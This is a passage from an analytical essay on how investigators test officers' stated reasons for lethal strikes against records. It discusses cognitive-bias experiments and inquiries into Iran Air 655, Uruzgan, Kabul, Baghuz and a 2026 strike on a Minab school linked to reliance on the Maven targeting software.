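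Individual psychology may also matter less than orders. Kahn and colleagues, who cite US Central Command's reliance on Maven in the war with Iran as a reason for their research, point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed those procedures would not be showing automation bias, and better training would not solve the problem.

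The experimental design suggests a useful safeguard. An army could require officers to record a provisional judgement before they see the score and a final decision afterwards. The two entries would help an investigator establish whether the score had changed the officer's mind. This would work only for targets that reach the officer through another channel, because officers already know the system's assessment of any target it nominates. For nominated targets, the army could mix in some files that the system had not flagged and see whether officers approved them too.

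### Hindsight bias

People who review a strike usually know whom it killed, and may know what analysts have since found in his calls. This knowledge can make the result seem more predictable than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli students short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible endings. He told some students that one of the four, often a false one, had happened, and did not tell the others the ending. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

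Students who did not know how the war had ended put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won likewise raised the average estimate of a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in every one, people who had read a given ending rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

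The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. A reviewer can easily do the same with a target folder. Four changes of SIM card look more suspicious once she has heard the dead man arrange a delivery of rifles. If he turns out to have been a baker, she may think the receipts for flour should have been obvious evidence of his work.

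In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. On average, they still rated the reported endings 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8. A third group had to guess how the students who had not been told had answered, and made much the same error. Yet the law requires courts to judge as if they did not know the outcome, as it required Rendulic's judges to do. Telling reviewers to disregard what they have learned since the decision is unlikely to be enough.

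The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's paper. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again. Seda and colleagues (2025) did not, and concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. Neither attempt involved military investigators, who have more training than students but often have a stake in the answer.

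An army could avoid much of the problem by copying Fischhoff's control group. It could give the folder, exactly as it stood before the strike, to officers who do not know the outcome and ask whether they would have approved the attack. The army would also have to give them folders from undisputed strikes and rejected nominations, because officers who saw only disputed strikes would soon guess that something had gone wrong.

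### Outcome bias

A reviewer can get the probabilities right and still judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon had to decide whether to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The surgeon operated. Students rated the decision more favourably when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died.

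The students knew everything relevant that the surgeon knew, including the 8 per cent, so the death gave them no reason to think he had overlooked something. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome, and again found the bias. Even participants who agreed that a decision should not be judged by its outcome showed it.

Because of outcome bias, an officer who approves a strike on good grounds is likely to get more credit if the target turns out to have been a fighter and more blame if he was a civilian. An army that finds an intercepted call about weapons after the strike and publicises it benefits from this bias, even if it never claims that the officer knew about the call.

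People can reasonably learn from an outcome when they do not know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey's students were given all of that information, but someone who reads about a strike in a newspaper is not. For that reader, whether the strike killed a civilian or a fighter is some evidence of how careful the officer was. The less an army discloses about the original intelligence, the more reasonable it is for outsiders to judge its officers by results.

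### Blame for following or overriding a machine

Officers may also consider whether others will judge them less harshly if things go wrong after they followed the system's recommendation. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested a similar question about doctors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received an AI system's advice on the dose of a drug, either accepted or rejected it, and harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. They showed no similar preference for a doctor who rejected advice to give an unusual dose and gave the standard one instead.

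Where targeting staff routinely approve the software's nominations, approval may be the equivalent of the standard dose. An officer who approves a mistaken nomination can point to both the system and normal practice, while one who rejects a nomination and lets a fighter escape has to defend his own judgement. If officers expect this, they have a reason to follow the system even when they doubt it. Their approvals would look like automation bias in the statistics, but the remedy would be to change how the army treats officers who reject nominations.

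A doctor, however, harms a patient he is trying to help, whereas a commander acts under orders and may kill one person to protect others. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz asked participants to judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent that had to choose between attacking a terrorist compound, which put a child at risk, and cancelling the strike, which risked a terrorist attack. Most thought that both the pilot and the machines should attack, but their patterns of blame differed between the pilot and the machines. The researchers attributed this to people seeing a pilot as part of a chain of command, which helps to justify what he does. The pilot had no algorithm to follow or override, so any claim about how the public would judge a commander who did is an extrapolation.

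### Choice blindness

An officer who has to defend a decision may sincerely give reasons that played no part in it. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) demonstrated how easily this can happen. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In some rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

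Participants noticed the swap at once in only about 13 per cent of these rounds, and the figure was no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers included every case in which someone later claimed to have suspected something. In most of the remaining rounds people explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. The researchers found very little difference between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

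People might remember a serious judgement better than a preference between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people how far they agreed with moral statements, some about current controversies such as Israel's use of force against Hamas and the civilian casualties it caused. They then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked participants to discuss their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

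Neither experiment suggests that an officer would forget whom he had agreed to kill. The participants made mistakes because someone they trusted had altered the record of their choice. An officer could make a similar mistake without anyone deceiving him if he prepares for an interview by rereading a target folder that analysts have added to since the strike. He might find the call about the rifles there and sincerely remember it as one of his reasons. Nobody has tested this on officers, but an investigator can easily guard against it by taking the officer's account before he sees the updated folder, then checking that account against the log of what the officer had opened before he approved the strike.

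## Official inquiries that compared the stated reason with the record

After four American attacks, investigators had recordings or logs to compare with the reasons officers gave. A warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and aircraft killed civilians in Uruzgan in Afghanistan (2010), Baghuz in Syria (2019) and Kabul (2021). The US military ran the official inquiry each time.

### Iran Air 655 and the ship's tapes

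On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the plane and killed all 290 people aboard.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the Iranian Airbus had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor, and that "electronic indications" had marked it as an F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, contradicted him on all these points, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows.

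Besides the crew's memories, Fogarty had data from the ship's computers, which had recorded radar tracks, transponder signals and many of the crew's button presses on magnetic tape. A courier took the tape to a Navy laboratory in Virginia. Fogarty's report, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), also summarises the message about the attack that the ship sent to its headquarters later that day.

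| | Ship's message | Tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet at missile launch, climbing to 13,500 at impact |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Transponder | Military code 1100, and 6675 on the mode that all aircraft can use | Only 6760, on the mode that all aircraft can use |

Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. The ship's message gives the same altitude. If that figure came from the same reading, the crew explained shooting down the plane by citing an altitude recorded after the missile hit.

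They need not have been lying. Before he fired, the captain, Will Rogers, had heard that the plane was descending, because the sailor who coordinated tactical information was calling out falling altitudes on an internal circuit. The first call came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The reported descent was therefore one of his actual reasons, even though the plane was climbing.

The confusion had begun about four minutes earlier, when another supervisor saw code 1100 on a separate readout and announced a possible F-14. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had left the readout set to Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away. The readout could then have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

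Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, why sailors remembered things that the tapes contradicted. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the sailor whose reports suggested a dive had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting the data to fit an attack once he believed the plane was an F-14. Fogarty did not prove this, and he also offered simpler explanations. The sailor might have read out only the plane's range, which others took for its altitude, or he might have mixed up the two numbers on his screen. The range was falling the whole time, so either mistake would have sounded like a dive.

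Some people had doubts before the ship fired its missiles. One officer in the control room jumped up and said the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the plane was not a threat.

Rogers also treated the plane's failure to answer repeated radio warnings as a sign that it was hostile. An attacker might well ignore such warnings, but so might an airline pilot busy climbing out, and Fogarty thought this pilot probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency. Of the 150 challenges American ships in the region had issued to aircraft in the previous month, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners, so the crew had some reason to expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But those figures cover only aircraft that a ship had already found suspicious, and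 more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately. Fogarty rejected this accusation. The American crew's radio calls support him, because it addressed one of its warnings to an "Iranian F-14" before firing.

### What the Aegis system recorded

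Fogarty's report supports neither of the two opposite stories told about Aegis, the ship's combat system. In one, Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter. Time reported this suspicion, but also reported that leaks from the inquiry blamed the sailors. In the other, which Kahn and colleagues repeat in their study of West Point cadets, the computer correctly identified the plane as civilian.

Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew labelled the plane themselves. One operator entered "unknown, assumed enemy" when it left the coast, and another later tagged it as an F-14. The altitude, speed and transponder code that Aegis recorded were consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft could send the same type of code and sometimes followed commercial routes. Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he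 had relied on the system's data alone. This is a serious criticism of how the crew used the data, but it does not mean that Aegis had identified the plane as an airliner.

The equipment also made the mistake easier to make. The large screens Rogers was watching could not display altitude, and the readout that produced code 1100 did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both.

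He also recommended that nobody face discipline. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, made one exception and sent a letter of censure to the ship's senior air-warfare officer. The officer had told Rogers as a fact that the plane was diving, when a quick look at the console in front of him would have shown it climbing. Crist wrote that this last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it had been decisive and recommended withdrawing the letter. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed.

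The tapes cannot resolve that disagreement because analysts could not recover what Rogers or the air-warfare officer had done at their consoles. There is excellent evidence of where the airliner was, but much less of what the two men looked at.

Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that "given what was in his mind at the time", no other course was prudent or responsible. This is close to the standard the Nuremberg judges applied to Rendulic. The test in Galić also depends on whether someone made reasonable use of the available information. Rogers had less than five minutes to deal with the plane while fighting a battle at sea, so he has a good argument that he had to trust his staff. The air-warfare officer was busy too, but checking the altitude would have taken him only a moment.

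### Uruzgan and what reached the ground commander

On 21 February 2010, American forces followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province for more than four hours before helicopters attacked. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while Holder's *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (2021) gives at least 16 dead.

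In its first statement, NATO described the targets as suspected insurgents on their way to attack an Afghan and NATO unit, but acknowledged that ground troops had found women and children afterwards. The commander of the nearby American special forces team did believe that insurgents were trying to outflank his men. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, examined how the commander came to believe this.

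A Predator drone crew in Nevada sent the commander information while analysts in Florida watched the same video. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the radio traffic and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom of information request. When the analysts reported a child near one of the vehicles, members of the crew doubted it. One asked why the analysts were so quick to call out kids but not a rifle. In later exchanges, the children were described as adolescents.

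McHale found that the drone crew had ignored or downplayed information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan had also failed to pass on evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat. The commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or which way they were going, and he may have honestly believed they were a threat. Like the soldiers in Gibraltar, he may therefore have an excuse that does not cover those who briefed him.

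Holder argues that the people involved had already decided to strike and then concentrated on meeting the conditions that would make it lawful, which meant finding weapons and "military aged males" in the vehicles, explaining away any women and children, and interpreting the convoy's movements as hostile. The transcripts contain some support for this. According to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on the blog Geographical Imaginations, the controller directing the aircraft said they needed positive identification "to start dropping". He may have wanted a justification for bombing, or he may have been following the rule that forbids bombing without one.

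Type Investigations (2013) goes further and says the crew's language conveyed a desire to attack almost from the start. Holder argues that the focus on compliance gave staff an incentive to read the evidence in ways that kept the strike lawful, and that they never seriously considered that the people in the vehicles might not be insurgents. Holder does not claim that anyone knew the passengers were civilians. Holder had no comparable transcripts from other strikes, so it is unclear how common this way of reading evidence is.

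When the convoy drove towards the soldiers, it seemed to be approaching to attack, and when it turned away, it seemed to be outflanking them. If a change of direction counts as hostile whichever way the driver turns, it provides no evidence that he is an insurgent.

The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Stars and Stripes wrote that the special operations headquarters still refused at first to report probable civilian deaths, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

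General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, some of them senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. These penalties were administrative, not criminal. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew, whose reporting McHale had called "inaccurate and unprofessional" (quoted by CTV News). The US Air Force (2010) used milder language in its own statement, which mentioned "discrepancies in communication" and listed the ground forces and command centres before its own crew.

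### The "righteous strike" in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a drone strike in a family's courtyard. Central Command said it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport, and that significant secondary explosions indicated the car had contained a substantial amount of explosives. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited the secondary explosion and called the attack a "righteous strike". He acknowledged that other people had died, but said the military did not yet know who they were.

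The second blast came after the strike, so even if explosives in the car had caused it, it could only have served as later confirmation. It soon proved to be poor evidence that the car had held explosives. New York Times reporters identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Security cameras at his office had filmed him that afternoon loading containers of water into the car. Weapons experts who examined images of the courtyard for the newspaper found none of the damage they would have expected from a car full of explosives. The military later suggested that a propane tank had caused the second blast.

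On 17 September, Central Command admitted that it had killed ten civilians, as many as seven of them children. Khan (2021), writing in the New York Times, describes the dead as members of one Afghan family.

In his November report, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, called the strike an honest mistake. He attributed it to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the people tracking the car interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed). He found no violation of law, including the law of war. The military had intelligence warning of an attack using a white Corolla, but that is one of the most common cars in Kabul, so seeing one was little reason for suspicion. The drone video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

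In December, the Pentagon announced that nobody would face discipline. The decision fits Said's finding that no one had broken the law, but an army can also discipline people for carelessness that isn't criminal, as McChrystal did after Uruzgan. An outsider would need to know what each person saw to judge whether the Pentagon was too lenient, and Said's full report is classified.

The New York Times obtained more of the record by suing for it, including the footage in *Newly Declassified Video Shows U.S. Killing of 10 Civilians in Drone Strike*. In January 2023, the newspaper reported on documents from Central Command's own investigation. According to the documents, analysts warned within minutes of the strike that civilians might have died, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children were dead. The military therefore had that assessment by the time Milley called the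 strike righteous, but the documents do not establish whether he had seen it.

Nobody has published evidence for the claim, made in some commentary, that an AI system misidentified Ahmadi's car. Said attributed the mistake to the people interpreting the video and intelligence. Showing that software misled them would require a record of what it displayed. People also blamed AI for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab.

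### Baghuz and the disputed strike log

On 18 March 2019, an American jet dropped three bombs on a crowd in Baghuz, where the Islamic State was defending its last territory in Syria. The public heard no official explanation until the New York Times investigated in 2021. Central Command then said the strike was legitimate self-defence and killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It could not say whether another 60 dead were civilians, partly because women and children had sometimes fought for the Islamic State.

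Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, trace the justification to allied Syrian fighters, who told the Americans that they were under attack and that there were no civilians in the area. An American special operations commander then called in the jet. The strike surprised staff at the air operations centre in Qatar, who were watching live drone video that showed women and children. One person there filed a formal report of possible war crimes. An analyst from the Pentagon inspector general's office later found only two people with weapons in the footage.

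The commander may not have seen the same video. Central Command said his unit had used a drone with lower-resolution video and did not know that a better one was overhead. If so, the better video is strong evidence of who was in the crowd but not of what he believed. It still counts as evidence available at the time if his unit could reasonably have asked the operations centre for it before the strike.

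Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee that a unit had made false entries in its strike log to cover up incidents. The military has not published the entries, so outsiders cannot check his claim. If he is right, the log is an after-the-fact justification, and investigators would have to check it against video, radio traffic or messages that the unit could not edit.

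General Michael Garrett reviewed the case for the Army and reported in May 2022. He found serious failures in how the military had reported and investigated the deaths, but no sign that anyone had meant to hide them. In his view, the commander had not broken the rules of engagement or the law of war. Garrett counted 52 dead fighters, one of them a child, and four dead civilians, but Waldman and Paradis write that more than 60 women and children died. The Pentagon disciplined nobody and published only a short summary of his review, which does not contain enough evidence to resolve the discrepancy.

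Strikes labelled self-defence also tend to leave less of a record. They bypass the usual targeting process and often have no intelligence package or estimate of civilian harm, according to a study by the research organisation RAND that Waldman and Paradis cite. The team that tracked civilian casualties in the war against the Islamic State also received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. An Air Force officer told the New York Times that self-defence strikes made up about 80 per cent of American sorties by late 2018. An army may have good reason to shorten its procedures when troops are in danger, but it then has less evidence to show later that the danger was real.

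### Who controls the record

Fogarty worked for Central Command, whose forces had shot down the airliner, and McHale was a deputy commander of US Forces Afghanistan. Said and Garrett did not belong to the units they examined, but they were part of the same military. In the Kunduz case, a civilian prosecutor examined the recordings.

Military investigators can still be frank about their own side. Fogarty showed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had given the public a false account, and McHale harshly criticized the drone crew. Both also had immediate access to recordings that a reporter might wait years to see. Their critical findings are strong evidence because the military had good reason to avoid them. When the military clears its own officers, readers have more need to see the evidence.

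The public versions can also leave out important facts. In the warnings quoted in Fogarty's report, the crew of the Vincennes said their ship was in international waters. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters when it fired. The ship's location weakens Crowe's earlier argument that Iran bore the principal responsibility for the disaster, though it does not change what the crew believed about the plane.

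For most strikes, even this much evidence never becomes public. Khan examined 1,311 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, but none of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. In many cases, the command that approved a strike also assessed it. Military officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They often dismissed reports because no bodies were visible in the video, even when the footage was too short to tell.

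Central Command's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, replied that an honest mistake based on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline. That principle is reasonable and close to the legal rule. But the assessment should establish whether an officer used the best available information, and assessors who watched a few seconds of video and spoke to no survivors had little basis for deciding that.

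## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's September investigation, which gives the most detailed account of how the school became a target.

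None of these officials defends the choice of target. In their account, the software is part of an excuse, because some staff expected it to warn them about outdated intelligence and it did not.

### What was visible by 2019

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Amnesty International says the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). New Lines Institute's *The legal implications of targeting a girls elementary school in Iran* cites an Al Jazeera analysis that found no access to the school from military checkpoints since 2016. Bloomberg concluded from commercial satellite images that the walls and separate entrances were completed in 2017. By any of these dates, the school had been separate from the compound for about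 nine years or more when the missiles hit.

A 2018 image of the school shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school also had its own website and was active on social media.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database used in targeting. The site kept its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

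An officer choosing targets in 2026 may have had no practical way to find that note. It is evidence that someone in the US government had noticed the changes, but not that the officer knew about them. The images and the website are stronger evidence against the officer, who could have looked at them without access to any colleague's files. Because they were available at the time, they bear directly on the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

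### A thousand targets in a day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets. Staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and check that they matched an operation's aims. With the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, they did much of that work in several minutes.

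No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several such teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and the team at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. The rules did not require its review, although such reviews had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, but the work includes mapping the civilians around a target, which should identify a school that has a website.

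Checking all 1,000 targets would have taken less time than one might expect. Spending ten minutes on a recent image of each would have taken about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 people. Because buildings don't move, staff could have started long before the final days of February. Lack of time is a much better excuse for the people who received the list late than for those who set the schedule.

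Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) attributes to CNN the more serious claim that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on Iranian targets. Press TV is owned by the Iranian state and has an obvious interest in this version. If system logs confirmed the claim for Minab, officers could no longer say they had relied on the software to warn them.

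### The strike and the dead

The air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The provincial governor said that missiles hit the school at 10.45. Staff had begun asking parents to collect their children at around 10.00, according to a resident who spoke to four people with direct knowledge of the attack. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* notes that this was about 15 minutes before the authorities closed all Iranian schools. It is not publicly known whether any American was watching the site in the hour before the missiles hit.

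Bloomberg reports that two missiles hit the building and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, says three hit the compound and that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

In early April, Minab's prosecutor announced the most detailed death toll, 156 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Of the pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, though many accounts call the school a girls' school. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Just Security reported at least 165 in March, and Iranian state media reported 168, which Military Times also attributes to UN and Iranian officials.

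A UN fact-finding mission attributes at least 178 civilian deaths to this strike and another on the same day in Lamerd. It counts 22 dead in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's count. The mission's figures may come from the same Iranian officials, so the match is weaker confirmation than an independent count would be.

### From blaming Iran to blaming old intelligence

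President Donald Trump at first suggested Iran was at fault. By early March, a preliminary internal review had found that US forces were probably responsible. In June, Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and cited an investigation. On 14 July, he said on Fox News that he doubted anyone could ever establish what had happened.

Some Pentagon staff had known since the first day, but that does not establish what Trump knew when he blamed Iran. A senior official declined to tell Bloomberg when the White House learned that the strike was a mistake, citing the continuing inquiry. It is equally unclear what General Milley knew when he defended the 2021 Kabul strike. Trump's July remark is harder to excuse as ignorance, because he had already cited an investigation himself.

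In March, CNN's sources said the mistake happened because Central Command had created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to include the school. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether AI had been used to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had checked it.

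Former military officials told Semafor within days that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had put stale information into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, made a similar argument to Military Times, adding that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. The introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, also raises the question of why Iran would put a school there. That is a fair question about Iran's duty to protect its civilians, but the school's location does little to explain the strike if, as the UN mission concluded, the Americans were aiming at the school building itself.

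The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September accepted that the intelligence was out of date but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. One Pentagon official involved in the inquiry admitted that they had been too confident in their intelligence, according to *Провал розвідки і технологій* in the Ukrainian outlet Focus.ua, which also retells Bloomberg's report.

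The explanations from March and September are compatible, because some people can leave an error in a database while others trust software to catch it. "Humans, not AI" is accurate about where the error came from but doesn't explain why nobody noticed it, and "overreliance on AI" also describes human behavior.

### What Maven does

Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, on one screen. Its maker, the American data company Palantir, has a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract for it. Staff use Maven to view possible targets, rank them, match them with weapons and coordinate attacks. Bloomberg describes a process in which Maven comes after the initial intelligence and before the later reviews. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part in that process.

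According to people involved in the inquiry, the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old label and was among the targets it recommended for the first day. The public does not know whether the software ranked the site or staff picked it from a list, whether a different ranking would have removed it, or what the screen displayed. If the screen showed that the last intelligence review was ten years old, an officer had a warning, but he had much less reason to stop if it displayed old and new labels in the same way.

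Military Times cites Pentagon data indicating that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. That figure concerns recognising things in images, and there is no public evidence that Maven mistook an image of the school for one of a barracks. By all accounts, the intelligence Maven received already mislabelled the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The claim that Claude, the language model in Maven, wrote a legal justification for each strike is unconfirmed, and nobody has published such a text for Minab.

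Outdated databases caused such mistakes before targeting software used AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the agency had picked the wrong building, and that the databases meant to catch such a mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. The Minab strike might therefore have happened without Maven. But if staff had spent hours on the target list, one of them might have opened a recent image. The best-supported criticism of Maven's role is that it let staff prepare many targets very quickly while some staff believed it was also checking the intelligence.

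### Palantir's reply

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

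Bloomberg's sources could not explain where that expectation came from, which is one of the most important gaps in the account. A trainer may have told staff that Maven would catch old intelligence, Maven may have caught some before, or staff may have assumed that it would. They may then have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated such errors, called errors of omission, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), where people using an automated aid in a flight simulation missed events that it failed to report.

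The significance of the lack of a warning from Maven depends on how often it flagged outdated entries. If it flagged nine in ten, an unflagged entry was considerably less likely than average to be outdated, but if it had no such function, the lack of a warning was no evidence that an entry was current. Central Command could have checked by putting ten outdated entries in a test list and counting the warnings.

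Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before February, though perhaps slower or less effective. The additions do not prove that Palantir was careless. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs.

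### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It called the strike an indiscriminate attack and found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a hit on the base next door. The mission also concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

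White House spokesperson Anna Kelly dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the administration had withdrawn from a council it considered anti-American and antisemitic. Neither reply addresses the wall or the classification. The report is not binding, and CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

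The mission also gives a different reason for the strike. It found that the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Bloomberg's sources describe a facility with an outdated label on a list of naval targets. Both could be true, since an officer might choose an old naval building because he believed a commander was inside. But the two reasons require different checks. A report about a commander has a source and a date, and somebody would have had to confirm that he was there that morning. Even if he was, the attackers would have had to weigh killing him against the expected harm to civilians. Records from before the strike would show which reason the officers acted on.

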